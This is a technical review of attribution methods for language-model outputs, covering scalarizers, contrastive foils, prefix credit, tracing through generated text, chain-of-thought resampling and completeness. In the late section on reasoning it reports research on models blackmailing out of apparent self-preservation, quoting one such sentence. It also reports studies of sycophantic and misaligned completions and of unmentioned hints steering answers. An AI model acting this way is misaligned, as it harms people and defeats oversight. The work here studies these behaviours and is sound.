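Many commercial models return text without probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen, their framework for applying LIME and SHAP to generated text, to work with these models too. It removes part of the input, has the model write a new answer, and measures how similar that answer is to the original. They compare six scalarizers, or ways of turning the output into a number.

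| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original answer under the model being explained |
| Sim | Similarity between embeddings of the two answers as wholes |
| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two answers by the similarity of their embeddings |
| BART | How probable a separate language model finds the original answer when it reads the new one |
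| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, using a summarisation model |
| Log NLI | How confidently a separate model judges that each answer implies the other |

Only Log Prob needs the probabilities of the model under study.

Log Prob measures how likely the original wording remains, while the other scalarizers measure how much the new answer differs from the original. Suppose that deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "enjoyed" from 0.9 to 0.6. If the model always picks the most probable token, it still writes "enjoyed". If the other tokens also stay the same, every text comparison gives the deleted sentence a score of zero, while Log Prob reflects the change. If the deletion instead makes the model write "liked", the log-probability of the original wording might fall sharply even though the meaning has hardly changed.

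A similarity score can also penalise differences that do not matter. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model answers "Where was Beyoncé born?" with "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing the words "and raised" from the source changes the output to "She was born in Houston", which answers the question equally well but scores only 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the original.

MExGen combines these scores with leave-one-out or with variants of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. C-LIME removes at most two or three units (sentences, phrases or words) at once and uses about five or ten runs per unit, while standard LIME uses thousands of runs. L-SHAP removes only a unit and its close neighbours.

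The choice of scalarizer had a large effect on the rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings on news summaries written by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, and on questions answered by Flan-T5-Large. Rankings from the five text comparisons had correlations of 0.63 to 0.95 with one another and 0.37 to 0.58 with the Log Prob ranking. Nguyen found similar disagreement between scores for a single token, although his scores all came from the model's own output layer.

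To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text until at least 20% of the input was gone and plotted how much the output changed. A method does well if the curve rises quickly. But measuring that change also requires a scalarizer, and an explanation generally did best when the same scalarizer produced and evaluated it. This seriously complicates comparisons between methods, because part of a method's lead may come from the choice of evaluation score. Log Prob depended least on that choice and did well under every evaluation score shown, so they recommend it when probabilities are available. Among scalarizers that work without probabilities, BERTScore was the closest substitute.

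With matched scores, MExGen usually beat PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP library. The table gives the area under each curve, where higher is better. Rows with different models may use different evaluation scores, so the numbers are best compared within a row.

| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (news summaries) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
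| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

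These figures come from the version published at ACL 2025. The 2024 preprint had no results for Llama-3-8B, and some of its other numbers differ. In the preprint, C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP on all five combinations of model and dataset, including Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where it scored 31.7 to PartitionSHAP's 30.7. In the final version, PartitionSHAP does better on that combination. The overall advantage over PartitionSHAP remains, but small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Leave-one-out also comes close to the more elaborate methods in every row, so most of the improvement over PartitionSHAP does not depend on them.

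The ACL version also compares C-LIME with asking the language model to explain itself. Researchers gave the model its own summary and the numbered pieces of the article, and asked it to rank the pieces by importance. On XSUM with Granite-3.3-8B, another small language model, C-LIME's advantage depended on the choice of score. With Log Prob, its result was about twice that of the self-explanation (18.9 against 9.5), but with BARTScore it was only about a quarter higher (15.4 against 12.4). With the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and BARTScore, its lead on CNN/Daily Mail was only 14.1 to 13.5.

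Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 people to judge the explanations. The participants worked at a large technology company and described themselves as machine-learning practitioners who use language models. They read news articles with DistilBART summaries and chose which of two heatmaps seemed to explain the summary better. BERTScore beat Log Prob by 57% to 35% on this question and by 64% to 31% on general preference, with the rest seeing no difference. Participants also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, although the two had done about equally well in the automated tests.

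Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perception, so it does not show that BERTScore is more faithful. Participants could not observe how the model used the article, and an attribution based on similar meaning may simply match what a reader would have highlighted. Their preference is useful for designing a product that shows heatmaps to users, but it is a reason for caution when auditing the model, because the explanation they found more convincing used no information about the model's probabilities.

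### Why this token rather than that one

All these scores ask what favoured an answer without specifying the alternative. Contrastive attribution names a foil and explains the difference between two scores. For a target token $t$ and foil $f$, that difference is

$$z_t - z_f = \log p_t - \log p_f$$

The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels. Comparing a token with a foil therefore gives the same result with either measure, whereas without a foil, switching between them reversed the ranking of "Superb" and "thin". The choice of measure would still matter if someone subtracted raw probabilities instead.

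This brings back the two-label problem that classifiers solve. For the film classifier, the gradient of the log-probability of "positive" is

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{pos}} = (1 - p_{\text{pos}})\,(\nabla z_{\text{pos}} - \nabla z_{\text{neg}})$$

so explaining the log-probability of one label already means contrasting it with the other. With a full vocabulary, the corresponding formula is

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k)$$

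The log-probability thus averages over every possible foil, with each foil weighted by its probability. That average can mix contrasts of grammar, meaning and tone, while choosing a single foil isolates one of them.

Yin and Neubig converted three existing methods in this way. For gradient methods, they differentiate the difference between the two token scores instead of a single score. For deletion, they compare how much each score falls when input token $i$ disappears:

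$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the model's score for a token and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. Evidence that helps both candidates equally cancels. To illustrate this with their prompt "Can you stop the dog from", suppose that "from" and "dog" contribute these amounts to three logits:

| Input token | "barking" | "crying" | "bark" | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "bark" |
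|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| "dog" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

An ordinary attribution for "barking" ranks "from" as the most important input word. If the attribution instead explains why the model chose "barking" over "crying", "from" no longer matters because both words are equally grammatical, and "dog" explains the choice. "Dog" stops mattering when the alternative is "bark", which leaves only the grammatical evidence.

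Yin and Neubig tested the idea in 2022 on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are tiny by current standards. They used pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests in which one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a rule. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which is acceptable, so a good explanation should rank it highly. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 types of sentence.

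For this type of sentence, gradient times input on GPT-2 performed worse than random scores. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the decisive word always ranks first, was 0.50, compared with 0.74 for random scores and 0.86 for the contrastive version of the method. Contrastive methods did better overall, and their advantage tended to grow with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction.

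Contrastive explanations also did much worse than ordinary ones on some sentences. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out "mice" and comes immediately before the noun. On sentences of this type, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version scored 0.51. The ordinary method may have scored well more because it is biased towards the word just before the prediction than because it identifies the grammatical cue, but the result still shows that contrast doesn't guarantee a better map.

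The second test measured whether explanations helped people predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, then guessed which word GPT-2 had favoured. They made 4,000 judgements in total, some with no explanation and others with one of four kinds.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Deletion | 63.1% |
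| Contrastive deletion | 64.6% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% |

The gains are small. With about 800 judgements per condition, the difference between 64.0% and 65.6% is roughly 13 answers, and a pooled test of the benefit from contrast gave a borderline p-value of 0.050. The students also saw the foil, because the task offered two words, whereas someone reading ordinary generated text sees only the word the model chose.

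### Who chooses the foil

People often leave the foil unspoken when they ask for an explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) discusses the problem, raised by the philosopher Peter Lipton in 1990, that explanations seldom state the alternative. A person who asks why the model wrote "enjoyed" might be thinking of "hated", "loved" or "watched". Each foil requires different evidence, and software cannot determine which one the person has in mind.

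Sometimes the research question suggests an obvious foil, the alternative output to compare against. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies contrastive attribution to speech-to-text systems, including ones that translate. When such a system translates "curious" as the feminine *curiosa*, someone studying gender bias would naturally compare it with the masculine *curioso*. An ordinary saliency map would combine the evidence for the word's meaning with the evidence for its gender.

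A user may also need to choose only the kind of contrast, such as gender or tense, rather than an exact foil from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig calculated contrastive explanations for common target words against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. For the target "he", the words "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. These groups came from GPT-2 and from single words, so they provide little evidence about longer answers.

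When a model makes a mistake, the foil could be the token that would have led to a correct answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures by small Qwen3 models. Four language models each proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then searched the most probable alternatives, including those suggested by stronger models, for a token that led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

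| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

About one failure in five yielded a pair that met all the conditions. Some answers had no single token at which they went wrong, or had several plausible ones, and others had no foil that led to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues could have included more cases by dropping the requirement for such a foil, but the contrast would then have been less clearly about the mistake. They found the attributions informative for only some of the usable cases.

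Their procedure makes the foil less arbitrary, since a token has to pass a test that other researchers can repeat. But for most of the failures they collected, they could not cleanly turn the open-ended text into a choice between two tokens.

### Contrasting whole answers

A difference between answers often has no counterpart in a single pair of tokens. One answer might flatter the user and another might disagree politely, with almost no wording in common. The formula extends easily to this case, with $A$ and $B$ as complete answers to the same prompt:

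$$\log P(A \mid x) - \log P(B \mid x)$$

If both answers begin with "The reviewer enjoyed the", those tokens cancel exactly, and the contrast starts where the texts diverge. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking for a single answer, but it can change the ranking for a pair of answers with different lengths, because it divides the two parts of the difference by different numbers. Shared opening words then no longer cancel completely.

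*CELL your Model* (2024) searches for a contrasting answer instead of naming one in advance. Its simpler search splits the prompt into pieces, replaces each piece in turn with other plausible text, and has the model answer every altered prompt. If a new response scores above a threshold, the search stops and reports that prompt and response as the contrast. If not, it keeps the most effective replacement and changes another piece. The method extends an earlier one for classifiers, where a change of label would signal success. For generated text, someone has to choose a score and a threshold to decide when a response is different enough.

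A team at OpenAI took the foil from the model's own behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used prompts to which a model sometimes responded badly and sometimes well. They paired bad and good answers to the same prompt and looked for internal features, found by a sparse autoencoder, that favoured the bad answer over the good one. With about two million features, removing each one separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of removal from gradients. For feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, the estimate is

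$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the model's activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the answer's loss, which is low when the answer is likely. A high value means that the feature is unusually active and makes the answer more probable. The researchers averaged $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt, subtracted the good answer's value from the bad answer's, and averaged the difference over many pairs.

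They studied two models. Learning to give inaccurate health information had made the first broadly misaligned, and the second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs from the first model and 148 from the second. To check the top 100 features from each analysis, they strengthened or suppressed each feature and generated new answers. GPT-5 graded the new answers in the first study. More of these features changed the behaviour than did 100 features chosen because their activity differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%.

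This check is more convincing than removing words and measuring the same score again, because it uses new answers and measures the behaviour the researchers cared about. But the result is about internal features and does not show which words in a prompt led to a particular bad answer.

The method also requires sorting complete answers into good and bad, which brings back two labels by grouping texts instead of tokens. This is practical when people can recognise the behaviour and the model shows it only some of the time. If the model always gives the bad answer to a prompt, sampling provides no foil, and a researcher would have to write one or take it from another model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against such substitutes because attribution is best suited to explaining answers the model itself produced.

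## Dividing credit between the prompt and the model's own words

After choosing a score to explain, a researcher has to decide which words can receive credit for it. This choice doesn't arise with a classifier, but the words a language model has already generated are both part of the output to explain and part of the input for the next word.

### Three questions about "noir"

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir." A person who asks where "noir" came from could mean three different things.

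Someone might want to know which of all the preceding words predicted a given word. Both the prompt and the French words the model has already written can then receive credit, and "Le chien est" receives most of it because those words greatly narrow down what can come next.

They might instead want to know which words in the prompt led the model to predict "noir", given the French it had already written. "Le chien est" then stays in the model's input but gets no score, and most of the credit goes to "black".

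Or they might want to know what in the prompt accounts for the whole translation, including "noir". The score is then the log-probability of all the French words, and "dog" should also receive credit because it explains "chien".

### The self-attribution fallacy

Each of these attributions is a valid answer to a different question. It is a mistake to treat credit given to the model's own words as an answer to a question about the prompt, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

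Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that is not in it. A developer runs an attribution method on the invented word, and most of the credit goes to the words of the summary just before it, with little going to the document. This doesn't show that the document played no part in the error, because the method only measured what helped to predict the next word, and a half-finished sentence is usually a good predictor of how it continues. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer has to make the summary's own words ineligible for credit. This choice affects how the developer tries to fix the error, since the first result points to how the model generates text and the second to a passage in the document.

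Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how much credit goes to the prompt and how much to the model's own words, in the same short factual answers from OLMoE-1B-7B that he used to compare scores.

| Part of the model's input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens (formatting that separates the turns) | 36% |

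Much of the template's share went to the token that marks the start of the text, which absorbs attention but carries no content. When the template is left out, the model's own words received about 45% of the remaining credit. That share could well be higher in longer texts, because these answers were short and the first token of an answer has no earlier answer tokens to credit.

When Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and the two top-five lists shared just over half their tokens on average. A developer therefore can't get the prompt-only answer by deleting the prefix's scores from a finished heatmap. The rankings differ because Integrated Gradients moves every eligible token from a blank baseline to its real value. In the first calculation the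 model's own words start out blank along with the prompt, while in the second they are present throughout.

### What holding the prefix fixed leaves out

Excluding the prefix avoids the fallacy but creates a different problem, because the prompt also influences later words by influencing earlier ones. French adjectives agree with their nouns, so a black dog is "chien noir" and a black cow is "vache noire". Suppose a model translates the two-word prompt "black dog" and writes "chien" with probability 0.95 and "vache" with probability 0.05. For "black cow", the probabilities are reversed. The chance that the next word is "noir" depends on both the prompt and the first French word:

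| Prompt | First word written | Probability of "noir" next |
|---|---|---|
| "black dog" | "chien" | 0.98 |
| "black cow" | "chien" | 0.96 |
| "black dog" | "vache" | 0.04 |
| "black cow" | "vache" | 0.02 |

If "chien" stays in place and we change "dog" to "cow", the probability of "noir" falls by only 0.02. This is the direct effect of the word "dog". To get its total effect, we let the model choose the first word again and average over the possibilities:

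$$P(y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{y_1} P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

For "black dog" this comes to 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.93. For "black cow" it is about 0.07. The total effect is therefore about 0.87, more than 40 times the direct effect. Nearly all the influence of "dog" on "noir" passes through the choice of "chien", and a method that holds "chien" fixed cannot detect it. (Direct here means not through the choice of words. Even with "chien" in place, the prompt can change the model's internal activations at that position, and later steps read those activations.)

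The same thing can happen with the hallucinated summary. Suppose the document mentions a company's office in Lyon, and the summary describes "a French company based in Paris". The mention of Lyon may have led the model to write "French", which then made "Paris" likely. If the words before "Paris" stay fixed, deleting Lyon from the document might barely change the probability of "Paris", and the developer would wrongly rule out the sentence that led to the error. Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that prompt-only scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, not to the model's total behaviour at that step.

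Explaining the whole answer avoids some of this loss. Changing "dog" to "cow" lowers the log-probability of "chien noir" by 2.96, of which 2.94 comes from "chien" and 0.02 from "noir". "Dog" therefore gets its full credit, almost all of it at the first word. This is sufficient for explaining why this exact text was likely, but credit is still lost when the target is only part of the text, such as a one-line answer after a page of reasoning.

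### Following credit through the generated text

Walker and Ewetz designed their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), for that situation. It first applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token, with all earlier tokens eligible. It then replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they sum to 1. For the two-word translation, the result might be:

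| Word to explain | Credit to "black" | Credit to "dog" | Credit to "chien" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chien" | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| "noir" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

CAGE passes the credit that "chien" received for "noir" back to the words that explain "chien". "Dog" ends up with 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42 and "black" with 0.58. If we ignored the path through "chien" and kept only the direct scores, "dog" would have just a sixth of the prompt's credit. For longer texts, a matrix $A$ holds all the scores, and the total influence is

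$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ those that pass through one generated token, and so on. The series ends because no token can influence an earlier one.

The calculation assumes that influence multiplies along a path, which isn't always true. Suppose a user's prompt includes a request for formal language, and this leads the model to write "chien" instead of the childish "toutou". Both nouns are masculine, so the request has no effect on "noir". But CAGE would still pass some of the credit for "noir" through "chien" to the request. Rescaling also means that all of the credit ends up with the prompt. If a model picks a character's name at random and repeats it later, CAGE traces the repetition back to the prompt, even though another draw would have produced another name. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph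 as a structured abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation. They drop negative scores because multiplying them along paths made the totals unstable.

They tested CAGE on four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five underlying attribution methods. One test used arithmetic word problems padded with distractors that literally read "Unrelated sentence." A good explanation of the final answer should credit every real sentence of the problem. The test counts a real sentence as covered if its share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal share. Averaged over the four models, the proportion of sentences covered was:

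| Underlying method | Direct scores only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Attention weights times Integrated Gradients | 0.356 | 0.388 |
| Deleting sentences, measuring the change across the vocabulary | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| Deleting sentences, measuring the drop in log-probability | 0.230 | 0.431 |
| Replacing sentences with plausible text | 0.252 | 0.451 |

CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Most of that improvement came from the last two methods in the table, which improved by an average of 87%, while the other three improved by about 9%. The measure also gives better scores to an even spread of credit, which CAGE may produce just by mixing many paths. The deletion tests don't have this weakness. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-ranked prompt sentences and measured how fast the output's probability fell. CAGE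 did better in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets and two closely related measures, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

Conversations in which an AI agent uses tools have a similar problem on a larger scale. An early tool result may reach the final answer only through several messages that restate it. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares scoring all earlier turns at once with tracing each intermediate assistant turn back through its own context. On TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, tracing raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over models and two scoring methods. But it also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a scorer that only compares the meaning of the texts, without using the model's internals. Much of the benefit therefore comes from following how information is repeated in the conversation, which is useful for finding sources but is weaker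 evidence about what the model used.

Other recent work suggests that tracing is unnecessary when the target is the whole response. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues that follows credit through generated tokens for a limited number of steps. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead keep the response fixed and do not trace credit through its words. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens masked, then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. They use the slope between the two runs, rather than the slope at a single point as in backpropagation, so the scores add up to the measured difference. A negative score means that a token made the response less likely.

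In a deletion test with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, and FlashTrace did best on the other three. On mathematics problems, the area under the deletion curve was 0.23 for DeltaTrace and 0.35 for FlashTrace (lower is better). This test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because it scores the full stored response, the quantity DeltaTrace divides. In a fairer comparison, on tasks with a few relevant sentences hidden among distractors, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text.

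### Better scores for a single step

The method of Pramanik and colleagues, HETA, improves the scores for one predicted token instead of tracing credit between tokens. For input token $i$ it computes

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much information can flow from the token to the prediction through the model's attention layers, and is zero if no path exists. $S_i$ is the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the change in the model's whole next-token distribution when a mask replaces the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

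The second derivatives are meant to detect words whose ordinary gradient is close to zero. They can help where the score curves, but not in Pramanik and colleagues' most detailed example, where a ReLU network's output is flat around the input and the second derivatives are therefore also zero.

HETA's reported scores are far higher than those of competing methods. In a test of long-range word associations, it scored 10.3 on GPT-J on a measure of how much disturbing important tokens shifts the output, and the next best method scored 2.05. Another test joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing an answer, and measured the share of attribution on the passage minus the share on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on the four models. Since the shares sum to 1, their difference cannot exceed 1, so these figures cannot be on the scale the paper defines.

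This second test explains the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything, so it cannot show how well a method divides credit between the prompt and the generated prefix. For longer targets, HETA adds up the scores for each token separately, the practice Walker and Ewetz criticise. In a test with longer targets, HETA matched the labelled evidence better than the next best method (0.81 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect), but no comparison with CAGE is reported. HETA is also slow. At 2,048 tokens, a thousand examples took 1,280 seconds on GPT-J, although approximations cut this to 610 seconds with little loss of quality.

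### One sampled answer and the range of answers

To find the total effect of "dog", we needed the probability of every possible first word, including "vache", which the model may not have written. Total effects therefore depend on the range of answers a model might give. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish studying this range from studying one particular text. They work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, and note that such a chain has no clear distinction between inputs and outputs.

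AttriCoT explains a single chain of reasoning. It removes one unit at a time, such as a sentence, from the question or the reasoning and measures the change in the average log-probability of each later unit. A linear model fitted to these changes gives a score for each pair of units. The method keeps the later text fixed, so the scores measure direct effects. One model run measures a removal's effect on all the later units, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored up to 15% to 30% higher than an earlier masking method in tests of how well the scores predicted the model's behaviour.

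Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, who developed that masking method, also studied the range of answers. They took 20 reasoning chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on difficult mathematics problems. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

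$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same. Because the model rewrites everything after sentence $S_i$, the divergence measures the total effect of $S_i$.

One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first counted four binary digits for each 6, which would have given the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large jump in accuracy at that sentence. An older technique, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, missed the jump because the model had not yet done the calculation.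 Across the 20 chains, resampling showed the largest total effects for sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps, while the forced-answer technique ranked calculations highest.

Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by blocking the model's attention to one sentence while leaving the text unchanged. The average rank correlation between the direct and resampled effects was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Random variation in the samples accounts for some of the disagreement, but we should also expect low agreement if much of the influence passes through intermediate sentences.

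When a researcher removes a sentence and resamples, the model can restore its content later in the chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the rest of the chain. They studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently out of self-preservation. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to eliminate, and eliminating them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail also had much smaller effects than sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced. Methods that edit a text therefore can't safely assume that the model will treat the result as its own reasoning.

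Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a prompt can influence a model's answer through the text the model generates. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions, they chose a reasoning chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of that chain to a prompt with no hint, so the hint could affect the answer only through those sentences, and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Some increase was expected because they had chosen chains that ended in the hinted answer. But the hint also changed the reasoning more generally. Across all the chains, the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, appeared 30% less often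 when the prompt contained a hint.

The better approach depends on the purpose. A developer investigating one false statement in a published summary needs to explain that text. An auditor who wants to know whether a hint, a name or an instruction tends to change a model's decisions needs the range of possible outputs, which takes far more computation. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would mean about 14,400 for one chain. AttriCoT would need roughly 150 runs, none of which generate new text. Neither approach can explain the random draw. If "enjoyed" and "loved" were equally likely, the prompt would explain those odds but not why "enjoyed" came up this time.

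### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models have the same problem, even though they have no left-to-right prefix. Once such a model fills in a masked word, later stages read that output as input, just as an autoregressive model reads the words it has already generated.

Nguyen notes that a researcher can ask at which stage an answer such as "Paris" became fixed, which words in the prompt explain the final answer, or what in the prompt and earlier versions of the text explains one intermediate version. The question about stages needs a different kind of test, because deleting a word does not remove a stage and the score of the final text does not split naturally into one part per stage. Nguyen proposes disturbing a stage and running the rest of the process to the end, which would measure a total effect, but he does not try this in his own experiments.

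If a language model can fill in words out of order, software that displays its attributions also has to record the order in which the model generated the words. If the model fills in "noir" before "chien" and never revises it, "noir" can receive credit for the choice of "chien", even though "noir" comes later in the sentence.

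## Whether the guarantees and tests still hold

The completeness guarantee and deletion tests were the two main reasons to trust attribution on classifiers. Both are weaker for language models, though often because of how the models are built and trained rather than because they write open-ended text.

### Completeness when a model switches experts

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness because adding up the slopes of a continuous function along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. This fails if the function jumps. Suppose a score rises steadily by 0.5 over the first half of the path, jumps by 1, then rises steadily by another 0.5. The total change is 2, but the slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so the attributions add up to only 1.

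Such jumps occur in mixture-of-experts models. A layer in these models contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router also sets how much each chosen expert contributes. These weights vary smoothly with the input, but the choice of experts changes abruptly. As Integrated Gradients moves from the blank baseline to the real text, a token can switch from one expert to another, and the output can jump.

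Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model from his other experiments. He calculated the remainder, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the score, as a percentage of that change. He did this first with the router choosing experts afresh at every step along the path, and then with it reusing the choices it had made for the real text. The table gives the median over 60 questions.

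| Steps along the path | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

More steps should shrink the remainder. They did with frozen routing, but with recomputed routing the remainder more than doubled before falling. A coding error probably doesn't explain this, because the same code gave almost exact results on a linear model. Nguyen also saw large, erratic remainders in small trials on two other mixture-of-experts models. But routing probably isn't the only problem, because even 17% is well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues usually achieved.

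Freezing the routing also changes which model the attributions explain. The path now runs through a modified model that processes blank text with experts chosen for the real text, and the attributions add up to the change in that model's output.

Nguyen treats the result as evidence that the generation process matters, but the jumps come from routing, which takes place within a single pass. They would therefore appear in a classifier built from experts and be absent from a language model without experts. He also found that the remainder generally shrank with more steps on Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, but the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data. Exact Shapley values avoid the problem because they only compare the scores of whole inputs, and so add up however abruptly the score changes.

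### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes words in order of attribution, highest first, and records the target score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with all the words removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Sarpong and Commey trace both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues' work on images.

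For example, suppose a prompt has three words, and the probability of the answer is 0.9 with all of them and 0.1 with none. Deleting the words in the order given by one ranking takes the probability through 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.375. Another ranking takes it through 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, an average of 0.625. The first ranking is better because its average is lower.

Nguyen's rule for generated text is to change only the words that can receive credit, keep everything else in place, and score the original answer again.

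By this standard, the attributions that failed completeness were still informative. Their token rankings beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, while a useless ranking would do so about half the time. The size of the remainder was only weakly correlated with how well the rankings did (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is a weak test, but a developer who rejected these attributions for failing completeness would have discarded useful rankings.

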